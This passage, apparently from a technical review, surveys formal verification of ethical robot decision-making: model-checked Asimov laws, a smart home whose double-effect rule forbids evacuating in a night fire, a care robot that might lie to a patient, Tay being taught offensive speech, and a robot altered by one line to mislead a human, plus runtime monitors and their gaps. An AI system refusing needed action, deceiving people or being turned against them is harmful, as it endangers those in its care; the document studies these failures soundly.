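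- First law: □(chosen(a) → ¬safer(b, a))
- Second law: □(chosen(a) ∧ obeys(b, a) → safer(a, b))
- Third law: □(chosen(a) ∧ survives(b, a) → safer(a, b) ∨ obeys(a, b))

The robot never chooses a task if another would be better for the human. It chooses a task that is worse at carrying out an order only if that task is better for the human. It chooses a task that is worse for itself only if that task is better for the human or better at carrying out the order. These statements of the laws follow Bremner and colleagues' verbal explanation. The formulas printed in their manuscript for the first and third laws do not match it.

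A decision module that never chose anything would satisfy all three properties, because each one begins with chosen(a). Bremner and colleagues therefore tried to prove a fourth property for three tasks, that the agent eventually chooses one:

◇(chosen(a) ∨ chosen(b) ∨ chosen(c))

The translator can turn the robot's Python rules into Java for AJPF because BDIPython, Bremner and colleagues' library, restricts what a rule can contain. For example, the body of a rule cannot include loops or "if" statements. The translator treats the rest of the robot's Python code as part of the environment, so the agent receives the measurements as inputs that AJPF can vary.

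### From 43 seconds to three days

With two tasks to choose from, AJPF proved each of the three laws in under a minute. With three tasks, Bremner and colleagues stopped the first attempt after a week because the model had grown too large. They succeeded after adding assumptions about the inputs.

| | Two tasks | Three tasks, no assumptions | Three tasks, with assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | 1,192 | Unfinished | 1,708,076 |
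| First law | 43 seconds | Abandoned after a week | 64 hours 10 minutes |
| Second law | 48 seconds | – | 72 hours 33 minutes |
| Third law | 52 seconds | – | 76 hours 19 minutes |

One extra task multiplied the number of states by more than 1,400, even with the assumptions. To see why, count the inputs. For each pair of tasks, the environment has to report which is better for the human. There are three possible answers: the first task, the second, or neither. There are also three answers for obedience and three for the robot's safety. The final comparison, of walking distance or waiting time, has only two, because Bremner and colleagues assume that it never ends in a tie. The number of possible reports about one pair is therefore

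3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 54

Two tasks make one pair, but three tasks make three pairs, and the environment can answer for each pair independently:

54³ = 157,464

Both figures count the inputs for one value of the agent's belief that the human is close to danger. Including both values, true and false, doubles them. The model has more states than inputs because the agent passes through several states while it deals with each input.

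This state explosion is faster than the one caused by on-off sensors, each of which doubles the number of combinations, because each new task must be compared with every existing task. Five tasks make ten pairs, which gives 54¹⁰, or about 200 quadrillion, combinations.

The robot compared five tasks in its rescue trials, three added by the planner module and two proposed by the controller. Bremner and colleagues argue that the three-task proof is sufficient because the planner adds three tasks, but the decision module also keeps the controller's tasks. The proof therefore doesn't directly cover the choice the robot made in the arena.

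The result very probably extends to five tasks. The module accepts a task only if it beats every other task in a two-way comparison, and each of the three laws concerns only two tasks at a time. If the comparison of a pair is correct, the number of other tasks shouldn't matter. This argument comes from the program's structure rather than from model checking. Someone could turn it into a deductive proof for any number of tasks, which would probably take less than three days of computing.

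### Inputs that could never occur

The environment in the abandoned run was unconstrained, so it could return any combination of answers. A successful proof would therefore hold whatever the world does. But the answers could also contradict each other. For example, the environment could return that task a is safer for the human than b, b safer than c, and c safer than a. No task is then best, so the agent chooses nothing. AJPF quickly found such a case and reported that the fourth property was false.

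Bremner and colleagues replaced this with a constrained environment, whose answers have to meet two conditions. Each comparison must be transitive, so if a is better than b and b is better than c, a must be better than c. The overall ranking of tasks must also be transitive, and if it puts one task ahead of another, it must never also put the second ahead of the first. AJPF then proved the fourth property in about three days, along with the three laws.

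About a quarter of the inputs remain, a smaller saving than one might expect. For a comparison with three possible answers, three tasks give 27 combinations. Two of these are circular, and in another six a beats b and b beats c but a only ties with c. Excluding these eight leaves 19. For the final comparison, six of the eight combinations remain. This reduces the total from 157,464 to 19³ × 6 = 41,154, and the condition on the overall ranking removes some more.

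The assumptions are barely restrictive here, because every comparison rests on measured distances or times, so the comparisons cannot form a cycle. Bremner and colleagues give informal proofs of this. The assumption that there are never exact ties is slightly less secure. If the two best tasks tied on every measurement, neither would beat the other, and the module would choose neither.

Other constraints are riskier. The proof about the bedroom assumed that someone who has let the robot in will not start dressing, which arithmetic cannot guarantee. Designers can at least use a runtime monitor to check for violations of such an assumption.

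### Faster checkers and closer models

Slow checking is normally accepted because it gives a proof about the code that will run. Bremner and colleagues acknowledge that their checking was slow but gave no such proof, because the code on the NAO was Python and AJPF checked a Java translation. They suggest building a model checker for Python or running the decision module on a Java-based version of Python.

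Another option is to translate the program into a compact model for a faster checker. *Model Checking of vGOAL* (Yang and Holvoet, 2024) cites an older comparison in which AJPF needed nine hours for a property that the SPIN checker verified in 65 seconds. But the translation could change the program's meaning. Yang and Holvoet address this with vGOAL, an agent language that can be translated automatically for two established model checkers, with a mathematical proof that the resulting model behaves as the language's definition requires.

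One test of the method used three robots that carry workpieces around a warehouse. The safety requirements were that the robots keep enough charge and stay in permitted places. With one delivery per robot, the model had 1,799 states and the whole process took about a minute and a half. With three deliveries each, the model had 45,743 states and the process took more than seven hours. Nearly all of that time was spent generating the model, and checking it took 24 minutes.

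As a shortcut, Yang and Holvoet also split the largest problem into 11 smaller ones, such as a single robot with all its deliveries or three robots with one delivery each, and checked these in a total of 25 minutes. If a small problem contains an error, so does the full system. But the full system can still contain errors when the small problems have none, so the shortcut is useful for debugging but can't replace the full proof.

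Two 2025 papers by Yang and Holvoet address how closely the model being checked matches the agent's program. In *Efficient Model Checking with Semantically-Equivalent Models for vGOAL*, the same code updates the agent's state when the agent runs and when the checker explores it, which removes one place where program and model could diverge. *Bridging the Semantic Gap in vGOAL for Verifiable Autonomous Decision-Making* reports that a closer match makes verification more computationally demanding, though still manageable in a warehouse case study with at most three robots.

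Automatic translation is also used for ordinary software agents. *Agentproof* (2026) describes a tool that extracts a model from an agent's workflow, meaning the graph of steps the agent can take. Without the tool, an engineer would have to write about 60 lines to describe the workflow of an eight-step email-sorting agent for SPIN. The tool looks for defects in the workflow's structure, so its results concern the order of the steps more than the quality of the decisions within them.

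In the aircraft study, the agent could be in only one context at a time, such as landing or taxiing. If two contexts overlapped and each had its own ranking, the agent might have no way to compare a concern from one with a concern from the other. According to *Formal Raising* (2026), later work by Ghosh and Smith combines model checking with deontic logic and allows for changes of context and several agents at once. It classifies actions as obligatory, permissible or forbidden, and also uses an uncrewed aircraft as its example.

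AJPF itself remains in use, mostly on very small agents. Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025), in *Safe-ROS*, gave a wheeled robot for nuclear inspection a safety agent with a single plan: if an obstacle is too close, stop. The original requirement was to stop immediately when an obstacle comes within five centimetres. AJPF has no way to express deadlines, so they proved a weaker property:

□(B too_close → ◇B stopped)

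Here B means "the agent believes". Benjumea and colleagues recognise that a robot could stop an hour later and still satisfy this formula. They suggest extracting the agent's code and checking it with a tool that can handle real time.

The proof has a further problem if the printed verification environment is complete. In that environment, the agent sometimes receives the information that it has stopped, but never that an obstacle is too close. The formula would then be true even for an agent with no plan, because the condition that should trigger the plan never arises. The agent probably works, since the robot stopped every time an obstacle came too close in laboratory tests. A simple way to catch this kind of mistake is to use the checker to try to prove that the agent never believes an obstacle is too close. If that proof succeeds, the environment needs fixing before anyone relies on the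 original proof.

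## How can one tell whether the rules themselves are right?

The proofs about the aircraft and the NAO show that each machine follows its ranking. *Formal Raising* says this kind of proof establishes that an agent picks the most ethical plan "according to a specified policy". If the policy is wrong, the proof certifies the wrong conduct. Dennis and Fisher ran into this problem with smart-home software that correctly applied a well-known ethical principle but would not evacuate a burning house at night.

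### The smart home that would not evacuate

*The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017) describes HERA (hybrid ethical reasoning agents), a software library for judging a robot's options by several ethical principles. In *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts*, Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues (2021) rebuilt HERA as Juno, a system in the MCAPL toolkit, so that AJPF could check it.

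The smart home used the principle of double effect, which comes from Catholic theology. Roughly, it can permit a harm that is a side effect of pursuing a good end, but not one that is the means to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives the example of two bombers who kill the same number of civilians. One aims at a military target and foresees the deaths, while the other aims at the civilians to weaken the enemy's resolve. The principle can permit only the first. *The principle of double effect applied to ethical dilemmas of social robots* (Bentzen, 2016) expresses the principle in logic, so that a program can decide whether an action is permissible by evaluating a formula.

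Dennis and Fisher's simplified model of the home has two actions, turning on the lights and attempting an evacuation, and two background facts, fire and daylight. Five rules determine what follows:

- lights on := turn lights on
- people can see := lights on ∨ daylight
- people leave := evacuation attempt ∧ people can see
- danger := fire
- people are safe := people leave ∨ ¬danger

The rule about danger comes from slides by Dennis, because the 2024 paper omits it. Having the lights on has a utility of −1, since it uses up resources, and people being safe has a utility of +10. Everything else counts as 0 here. If a fire breaks out at night, the house has four options:

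| Option | Result | Total utility |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | People stay in danger | 0 |
| Turn on the lights | People can see but stay in danger | −1 |
| Attempt an evacuation | People cannot see, so they stay in danger | 0 |
| Do both | People leave and are safe | −1 + 10 = 9 |

Going by the totals, the house should do both. But the principle of double effect sets five conditions:

1. The action itself does not have negative utility.
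2. No intended consequence has negative utility.
3. At least one intended consequence has positive utility.
4. No negative consequence is the means to a positive one.
5. The total utility is positive.

For condition 4, Juno counts x as a cause of y if both occur and y would not have occurred without x. To test this, it switches x off in the model, leaves the other rules in place and recalculates. With the lights off, nobody can see, so nobody leaves and nobody is safe. The lights (−1) are therefore the means to safety (+10), and the principle forbids the only option that would save anyone. The other three options fail condition 5, and when Juno finds no permissible action, it does nothing.

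By day, people can see without the lights and this obstacle disappears, so a daytime test would not reveal it.

Dennis and Fisher could read every line of the model, which fits on half a page, but they still missed the problem because they had not fully grasped what condition 4 implied. Transparency helped them afterwards, since they could trace the refusal to a single −1. HERA can do some of this tracing itself. Lindner and colleagues built HERA into a robot called IMMANUEL, which can name the condition that an action violates, for example by telling someone not to lie because lying would use a bad means.

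### Is the repair principled?

Dennis and Fisher report that Juno's developers could not agree on a fix. They now lean towards making the use of resources a separate consequence, which the 2021 paper had already done in one of its examples:

electricity consumed := lights on

The −1 moves to the new consequence, "electricity consumed". If Juno switches off this consequence in the model, the lights stay on and people still escape, so electricity use is now a side effect and condition 4 holds. The total is still 9. The example as printed needs one more change because it also fails condition 3. It lists leaving the house as an intended consequence but does not list being safe as one.

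But no real lamp stays lit without electricity. A modeller could just as reasonably say that consuming electricity causes the light, and then the house would refuse again. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, the difficulty of separating a side effect from something so close to the means that it seems part of it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no clear solution has emerged. The entry also describes Joshua Knobe's finding that people are more likely to call a result intentional if they disapprove of it. Modellers who already know that the house should evacuate may likewise prefer whichever causal rule allows it.

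Changing condition 4 would be more principled. The traditional principle is about grave harms, such as killing someone. People often cause lesser harms as a means to a good end, as when a dentist probes a sore tooth to find out where it hurts. Juno's formula applies the same ban to any negative number, however small. If condition 4 covered only serious harms, the house could evacuate whether the causal rule is that electricity causes light or that light consumes electricity. Somebody would have to decide which harms are serious, but a resident could help answer that ethical question, unlike a question about the direction of a causal rule.

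The formal principle can also be too lenient. Lindner and colleagues describe an overloaded boat that will sink with four people aboard unless the crew throws the biggest one into the sea. HERA's version of the principle permits this. He would drown anyway if the crew did nothing, so by HERA's definition throwing him overboard does not cause his death.

### Two kinds of property

Dennis and Fisher distinguish two kinds of property one can try to prove about an ethical reasoner. An implementation property holds if the program applies its theory correctly, which often means that it always picks the least unethical option according to that theory. The proofs about the NAO were of this kind, with Asimov's laws as a test code. A scenario property holds if the program does the right thing in a situation where people know what that is.

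The smart home's refusal was correct by the standard of its theory, so an implementation proof would not have exposed it. It violates an obvious scenario property, which Dennis and colleagues write as:

□(B fire → ◇D evacuate)

AJPF checks that whenever the agent believes there is a fire, it eventually attempts an evacuation. The check covers every combination and sequence of contexts in the model, such as night, noisy children or a parent watching television. Dennis and colleagues proved the property for two other versions of Juno, one utilitarian and one Kantian.

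The formula also has a gap, because D means only that the agent attempts the action. In the 2024 model, nobody gets out if the agent attempts an evacuation in the dark. A house that announced an evacuation but left the lights off would still satisfy the formula, so a better property would also require that people can see.

A system that forbids everything would pass any check for wrongdoing, so rules also need to be checked for what they allow. *A Computational Ethical Framework for Financial Digital Phenotyping for Mental Health* (2026) describes a set of rules for collecting financial data. Its developers first confirmed that the rules were consistent, which reveals little about realistic behaviour. They then gave a solver one violation of each rule, such as using data after someone had withdrawn consent, and the solver ruled out all of them. Finally, they confirmed that the rules allow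 data collection when every requirement is met. The smart home needed this last kind of check because its fault was forbidding an action it should have taken.

### Approval by stakeholders

Rules that people approve individually can still fail in combination. Dennis and Fisher use the smart home to show this. Their example counters the argument that, if the people affected can read and approve explicit rules, a program that follows them is "correct by construction" and needs no further verification. A resident would probably agree that electricity has a small cost, that safety matters much more, and that one should not use bad means for good ends. Each statement is reasonable by itself, but together they make the house fail. The pairs of SLEEC rules that conflicted had the same weakness.

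People could approve outcomes as well as rules. Any resident can reject the statement "In a fire at night, this house will do nothing" without knowing what a causal model is. Charisi and colleagues suggest that a care robot could explain what would happen in different situations while its user chooses the settings. They also warn that many users may keep the default, which leaves the choice to the manufacturer.

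Approval also depends on whom the developers ask. In *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics*, Cave, Nyrup and colleagues (2018) see no reason to expect one uncontroversial account of how an ethical machine should behave. They point out that societies still reach workable compromises through courts, votes and public consultations, which people accept even when they dislike the result. Approval from a few invited residents doesn't have that standing. Dennis and colleagues themselves ask who is missing from such consultations, and when society's values should override those of the people consulted.

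### Dilemmas without an agreed answer

A scenario property requires a right answer, but some dilemmas have no answer that everyone accepts. In the best-known dilemma, the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. People disagree about many versions of this problem, and small changes in the description can change their answers.

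HERA's developers respond by giving a robot several principles. In one example, a care robot could get the elderly Mr Smith to exercise by falsely telling him that it will end up in the junkyard if he doesn't. The utilitarian principle requires the lie because his health outweighs a false belief, but the principle of double effect forbids it because the false belief is the means to his health. Lindner and colleagues suggest that a robot whose principles conflict could hesitate and ask people. That seems sensible for an exercise programme, but a robot facing the trolley problem would have no time to ask.

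Another approach is to compare the machine's decisions with experts' judgments. Winfield, Michael and colleagues, in *Machine Ethics*, describe an "ethical Turing test" in which five ethicists said whether they agreed with a program's decisions. Agreement ranged from 75 to 100 per cent across types of decision. The most contested type was whether a health worker should accept a patient's decision about treatment or try to change their mind. This is useful evidence that a program's choices are defensible, but the five ethicists could all be wrong in the same way, and the test doesn't show who was right when they disagreed with the program.

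Much can still be checked despite disagreement about hard cases. Juno's utilitarian and Kantian versions both evacuate in a fire, but they differ over whether to switch on a games console to keep noisy children quiet. The utilitarian house does so whenever a parent wants to watch television or wrap Christmas presents. The Kantian house does so only for the presents, because Kant's principle forbids using people merely as a means, and in this model the children benefit from the presents but not from the television.

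The Kantian principle rules out some options but does not rank the rest, so on a quiet evening a system using it alone would be as likely to evacuate the house as to turn on the lights. Dennis and colleagues therefore added the utilitarian reasoner to choose among the permitted actions. The evacuation proof covers this combination of two theories, so a resident who sees a label such as "Kantian" learns only part of what was verified.

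### Rules that change with the user

A robot may also revise its rules as it learns what its users value. Lindner and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately absurd problem, in which a robot does not know whether baking people a cake is good or bad, or whether killing them is. It starts with four equally likely models, one for each combination of answers. It assumes that people praise good things with probability 0.8 and bad things with probability 0.2, and criticise bad things with probability 0.8 and good things with probability 0.2.

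Suppose that someone praises a cake and someone else condemns a death. The probability that death is good falls from 0.5 to

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.2

By the utilitarian principle, the robot is now 20 per cent confident that killing is permissible. The arithmetic is correct, and more evidence would lower the figure, but nobody would want the robot to act in the meantime.

Earlier proofs don't cover rules that a robot revises as it learns, so Dennis and Fisher suggest rechecking them. If the robot stores what it learns as explicit rules or rankings, it could test these against standard scenarios and raise an alarm if a user's preferences seem to contradict ordinary ethics. Charisi and colleagues propose limiting what the robot can learn. For example, a fixed policy could govern decisions that might kill someone, while the robot learns from its owner how to handle less serious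 matters such as autonomy.

The fixed part also protects against people who teach the system bad behaviour. Charisi and colleagues give the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from conversation. Users taught it to make offensive statements, and Microsoft took it offline 16 hours after launch. Rechecking against scenarios would catch only the bad lessons that someone had thought to test for.

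Users can also change Juno's rules deliberately, perhaps because they have changed their minds about screen time. If an edit breaks the fire property, the model checker returns a counterexample that shows the user when the house would not be evacuated. This transparency is especially useful, but it depends on the user running the check before relying on the new rules.

### Turning an ethical robot against people

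In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield worry instead that someone could replace a robot's good rules with bad ones. A one-line change made their robot Walter take a human player's reward, and Walter also had an aggressive version.

In the game, a second robot plays the human and walks towards one of two buttons, only one of which wins. Walter knows which one and can point to either. It predicts where the human will end up after each of its possible actions and gives the outcome a score, q_human. The score is close to 1 if she ends up far from the wrong button and about 0.08 if she ends up on it. A similar score, q_robot, describes the outcome for Walter. One line determines what Walter tries to maximise:

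| Version | Walter maximises | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical | q_human | Points to the right button when she heads for the wrong one |
| Competitive | q_robot | Goes to the right button itself |
| Aggressive | −q_human | Points to the wrong button when she heads for the right one |

The aggressive version gains nothing from this. Vanderelst and Winfield argue that the problem is general, because the knowledge of people's goals and weaknesses that a robot needs to help them can also be used to harm them. They conclude that without laws and governance, work on ethical robots will increase the risk of misuse.

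They consider a technical defence in which the robot must authenticate its ethical rules with a secure server and shuts down if the check fails. This would stop a careless owner, but they doubt it would deter a determined designer or hacker. Dennis and colleagues accept that their own methods could equally encode unethical behaviour, but they reply that clear, readable rules make it harder for a company to develop and deploy an unethical robot openly.

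Winfield and Vanderelst (2017) say in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition* that their approach, used in Walter's ethical layer, relies on simulating actions instead of verifying logical statements. A verified design would be no safer from tampering, though. Only a scenario property would expose the change, as with the aircraft's reversed ranks. One could require Walter to point to the right button whenever the human heads for the wrong one, a requirement that both altered versions fail.

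The objection is therefore a good reason not to treat ethical software as protection against malicious people. It is a weaker reason to avoid explicit ethical modules, because an opaque robot that can predict and influence people can be abused in the same way. A separate module makes the rules easier to find, both for a saboteur who wants to change them and for an inspector who wants to check them. Inspection helps only if the robot runs the code that was inspected, and a dishonest manufacturer could submit one version and sell another.

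## How far does a proof about decisions reach into the physical robot?

Model checking showed that the NAO's decision module follows its rules, but a person in its care could still get hurt. Bremner and colleagues concede that nobody can show that an agent in an unpredictable world always does the right thing, but they claim that "we can show its actions are taken for the right reasons". In the NAO's simulation, a person stops for the robot. If a real person walks around it and keeps going, the rescue fails, even though the robot chose correctly given its predictions.

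The laboratory also made perception easy. Four cameras tracked reflective markers on both robots and on the objects 30 times a second, so the NAO never had to find anyone with its own sensors. A household robot has to recognise people who wear no markers, and its wheels have to carry out its software's decisions.

### One metre, from camera to motors

Suppose a household robot must not approach a person closer than one metre. A model checker could prove this about its agent:

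□(B person_close → ¬D approach)

Whenever the agent believes (B) that a person is within a metre, it does not order (D) a movement towards them. The decision is only one of five links between the person and the wheels:

| Link | Job | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Measure the distance to each person | Someone is sitting behind the sofa, out of view |
| Belief | Turn the distance into "person close" or "nobody close" | The camera measures 1.05 metres when the true distance is 0.95 |
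| Decision | Never approach a person believed to be close | The code on the robot differs from the code in the proof |
| Planner | Find a route that stays a metre away from people | Its map shows where the person was ten seconds ago |
| Motors | Follow the route and stop on command | The wheels slip on a wet floor |

The formula stays true even when the camera, the planner or the motors fail. If the camera misses someone, the agent never forms the belief that the person is there, so the formula requires nothing of it. If the planner or the motors fail, the agent has still ordered a permitted movement, even though the robot has made a different one.

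### Contracts between components

Engineers can extend the argument beyond the agent by giving every component a contract. If the input i satisfies the assumption A, the output o will eventually satisfy the guarantee G:

A(i) → ◇G(o)

Cardoso, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Compositional Verification for Modular Robotic Systems*, give a rule for joining two components when the output of one is the input of the next. If G₁ implies A₂, then

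A₁ → ◇G₁ and A₂ → ◇G₂ together give A₁ → ◇G₂

Applying the rule repeatedly gives a contract for a longer chain. The example is a rover with three components: detection, a planner and an agent. In a simplified version, the rover stands at one end of the bottom row of a three-by-three grid. Its goal is at the other end, and a person stands between them.

1. **Detection** guarantees that it reports every occupied square. It reports the middle of the bottom row.
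2. **The planner** assumes that this report is complete and guarantees that its plans avoid every occupied square. Its shortest plan goes through the middle row and covers five squares.
3. **The agent** assumes that all the plans avoid occupied squares and guarantees that it picks the shortest. It picks the plan with five squares.

Suppose the engineers realise that the camera cannot see behind crates. Detection can then guarantee only that it reports every *visible* person. This no longer implies the planner's assumption, so the chain fails, and the engineers can see this before they switch the rover on. They might add a second camera or have the planner treat hidden squares as occupied.

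A camera that misses a person in plain view causes a worse problem, because the contracts are still compatible. Detection reports an empty grid. The planner offers the straight three-square route, the agent picks it because it is the shortest, and the rover drives into the person. Neither the planner nor the agent has broken its contract, because the assumption each relied on was false.

Cardoso and colleagues formally verified the planner and the agent, but they would only test detection, because it may contain a learned component. The planner and the agent both depend on detection, so the first guarantee in the chain has the weakest support.

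The rule's conclusion contains only the last guarantee, which here is that the agent picks the shortest plan, so engineers who want the whole chain to guarantee safety must repeat "avoids occupied squares" in the agent's contract. The rule also sets no deadline, because it uses the operator ◇. The proof that the wheeled inspection robot stops for obstacles has the same weakness.

### The rover in the waste store

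*A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea into a method for robots that run on ROS. Engineers write a contract for each component in RCL (ROS Contract Language), listing its inputs, outputs, assumptions, guarantees and the ROS message channels it uses. They combine the contracts by hand, using rules for chains, branches and joins, and verify each component by whatever method suits it. A tool called Vanda then translates the guarantees into runtime monitors, which are programs that check the robot's behaviour as it operates.

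The main case study is a simulated rover that inspects 12 waypoints in a nuclear waste store and heads for the exit if it detects dangerous radiation. Its four components have very different kinds of evidence behind them:

| Component | Guarantee | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Localisation | Gives exactly one estimated position | Code review |
| Navigation | Reports arrival when the estimated position matches the destination | 47 simulated trips |
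| Radiation sensor | Labels readings green below 120, orange from 120 and red from 250 | Proof by hand |
| Agent | Inspects each waypoint and moves on, or leaves if the label is orange or red | Model checking with AJPF |

The localisation component is guaranteed to report a single position, but not necessarily the correct one. Luckcuck and colleagues reviewed its code instead of testing it because the simulated sensors had no noise, so a test would have shown little.

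On the 47 trips, the rover stopped an average of 21.4 centimetres from its destination, and 43 centimetres away at worst. Luckcuck and colleagues accept this because they had set a tolerance of 25 centimetres in each direction. But the worst stop was outside that tolerance, since even the corners of the square it defines are only 35 centimetres from the destination. That stop could still satisfy the contract, which concerns the rover's estimated position, if the estimate was wrong. This would do little to reassure a person at home, because a robot heading for a spot one metre from them could overshoot by 43 centimetres and stop 57 centimetres away.

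The paper also gives a standard deviation of four millimetres as evidence that the rover nearly always stops about 21 centimetres away. The best result was eight centimetres and the worst was 43, so the standard deviation over 47 trips must be at least 3.7 centimetres. The intended unit was probably centimetres.

The agent's proof is itself limited because the command "inspect" does not name a waypoint. An agent could skip waypoint 4 and satisfy the formula by inspecting waypoint 5. Luckcuck and colleagues noticed this and also checked that the agent believes it has inspected each waypoint. But the agent adds that belief itself, immediately after giving the command, so the check cannot show that the sensor took a reading.

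The contract also raises a validation problem. Under the written requirements, the rover abandons its mission only when the radiation is red, but the contract also sends it to the exit at orange. The contract is more cautious, but following it can leave required waypoints uninspected.

Contracts let engineers replace a component without verifying the others again. Luckcuck and colleagues demonstrate this with a second version of the agent, written in a different language and verified against the same contract. Of 56 published verification projects they examined, they judged that their method would suit 20. Another 20 involved swarms or similar systems with no fixed number of members, which the method's rules cannot yet handle.

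### What Vanda's monitors check

Vanda's monitors run on ROSMonitoring, a framework that adds monitors to a ROS robot as extra components. The monitors intercept messages between the other components and check them against a formal property. Over 30 runs of the simulated rover, they caused almost no delay. Luckcuck and colleagues add that this holds when monitors only detect failures, and that monitors that enforce correct behaviour add more overhead.

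Vanda translates guarantees into monitors, but not assumptions. This matters little between two software components, because one component's assumption follows from another's guarantee, which already has a monitor. Assumptions about the outside world are left unmonitored. If the household robot used Vanda, for example, no monitor would check the assumption that a person who has let the robot into the bedroom will not start dressing. Luckcuck and colleagues suggest adding monitors for such assumptions in future.

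A monitor can also contain mistakes. Under its contract, the agent moves on from a safe waypoint once it has inspected that waypoint. The printed monitor omits the inspection condition, so it would report a violation whenever the rover reached a safe waypoint and correctly began its inspection. This may only be a slip in the printed listing, but it shows that monitors need checking too.

### Grasping a dead rocket motor

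*Formal Modelling and Runtime Verification of Autonomous Grasping for Active Debris Removal* (Farrell, Mavrakis and colleagues, 2022) applies the same combination of proofs and monitors to physical hardware, the robotic arm for capturing space debris. The arm photographs a spent rocket motor with a depth camera, chooses where to grip the nozzle, takes hold and pulls the motor closer. According to *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (2025), the system was almost complete when verification began. Farrell and colleagues count 20 requirements in their workshop report.

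The team used Dafny for the software that chooses the grip. In Dafny, programmers write a program together with its assumptions and guarantees, and an automatic prover checks that the program meets the guarantees under those assumptions. The team proved that image processing never passes on an empty set of points, and that the chosen grip is the best-scoring of those calculated.

These proofs concern a Dafny model of the Python software. Dafny lacked some of the library functions that the Python code uses, so the team wrote simplified versions. One of their filters returns the original points when it would otherwise remove them all. If the real library function returns nothing in that case, the robot can break a requirement that the model satisfies.

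Monitors checked eight requirements, including some that Dafny could not easily handle. One is that the gripper closes only near the chosen point. Each time the gripper closes, the monitor checks whether it is near that point. If it is not, the verdict becomes "violated" and stays that way. Until a run ends, the monitor can confirm only that the robot has complied so far.

To test the monitors, the team weakened the grip to 40 newtons. The motor slipped out as the arm pulled, and the monitors for grip force and pulling distance both reported violations.

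Even with no injected faults, the hardware also failed two requirements that the simulation had met. The gripper could not always reach the first, a grip of 180 newtons, which turned out to be its maximum. The arm's safety mode stopped it from meeting the second, a minimum distance for pulling the motor. The team changed the force requirement to a range of 100 to 180 newtons and cut the minimum pulling distance by a third.

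That is reasonable for a gripper, especially as the team based the new force range on experiments, but it would be a bad way to handle an ethical constraint. If a household robot cannot stop before it comes within a metre of someone, its engineers should not change the rule to 80 centimetres on their own. The people who chose one metre should decide whether a shorter distance is acceptable or the robot must drive more slowly.

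Other requirements passed because of how the team set up the trial. For example, the motor had to be motionless before contact, and it was, because nobody moved it. Farrell and colleagues say a real mission would need a way to check that the motor is motionless.

### When an assumption stops being true

In *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues (2016) propose monitoring a proof's assumptions about the environment during operation, because nobody can confirm them until the environment is known. They also verify the monitor in advance, so that its alarms correspond to real violations. This check would catch a mistake like the missing condition in the rover's monitor.

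*Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications* (2024) describes a monitor that, at each step, compares what the robot sensed, what it did and what it sensed next. If the household robot sensed that no one was dressing, entered the bedroom and then sensed someone dressing, this would violate the assumption behind the bedroom proof. The monitor reports which assumption failed so that the robot can respond to that failure.

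The approach also helps with components that are too complex to verify. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) considers a neural network that interprets sensor data. The method calculates the weakest assumption about the network's outputs under which the rest of the system is safe, and a monitor then checks whether the outputs satisfy it.

Monitors can extend the range of conditions in which a robot is safe. *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments* (2016) describes a system whose designers made assumptions about a moving obstacle. By using a monitor to check those assumptions, they could ensure safety in more situations than the assumptions covered.

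But a monitor's reliability depends on its information. Ferrando and Malvone (2024), in *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information*, point out that a robot's sensors may be faulty, which leaves the monitor with incomplete information. If the one-metre monitor takes its distances from the camera that missed the person, it will miss them too. A separate laser sensor would be more useful than a second program reading the same images.

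### Too late to act

By the time a monitor for the bedroom assumption detects a violation, the robot is already in the room with someone who is dressing. The robot can leave and apologise, but it has still intruded. In the debris trial, the monitor received the reading of 40 newtons just before the message that the arm had lost the motor. The monitors read log files after the event, but even live monitors would have had almost no time to respond.

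Monitoring distance gives more warning. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes a vehicle that stops safely if another vehicle comes closer than its verified model allows. The workshop report by Farrell and colleagues describes a simulated warehouse where ROSMonitoring checks the distance between a human worker and a robot hanging from an overhead frame.

An alarm meant to protect a distance of one metre has to go off before the robot gets that close. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* (2026) lists what the clearance must cover when a spacecraft approaches an object: errors in the estimated position, movement during sensing and computing, deviation from the planned path, and braking. The same calculation works for a household robot. Suppose it drives at half a metre per second, takes 0.2 seconds to react and needs half a second to brake to a stop. Distances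 below are in centimetres.

| | Person standing still | Person walking towards the robot at 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to protect | 100 | 100 |
| Error in the measured distance | 10 | 10 |
| Approach during the reaction time | 10 | 30 |
| Deviation from the planned path | 5 | 5 |
| Approach during braking | 12.5 | 62.5 |
| **Distance at which the alarm must go off** | **137.5** | **207.5** |

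If the alarm goes off at a measured distance of one metre, the robot could end up 62.5 centimetres from a person who is standing still. A person walking towards the robot could collide with it before it stops.

An alarm at two metres would solve this, but the robot would hardly ever move in a small house. Driving more slowly is often better, because halving the robot's speed cuts its braking distance to a quarter. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* recommends slowing down or taking another measurement while there is still room to recover.

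The emergency response also depends on assumptions. The same paper describes a backup controller for a laboratory spacecraft, whose guarantee depends on limits to outside disturbances and on what the actuators can do. If a wet floor doubled the household robot's braking distance, both totals in the table would be too small. The e-puck's rescues also showed that stopping is not always safe.

### Can the evidence add up to one number?

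The evidence about the rover's components came from a code review, 47 simulated trips, a proof by hand and a model check. A regulator might reasonably ask how much confidence this evidence justifies in the robot as a whole.

Cardoso and colleagues address this question for their three-component rover with a table of methods. They use only testing for detection, but testing, simulation and formal methods for the planner and the agent. They argue that using several methods increases confidence, which is sensible because tests and proofs catch different faults. However, the number of methods does not measure how likely the robot is to fail, and Luckcuck and colleagues still leave that calculation to future work.

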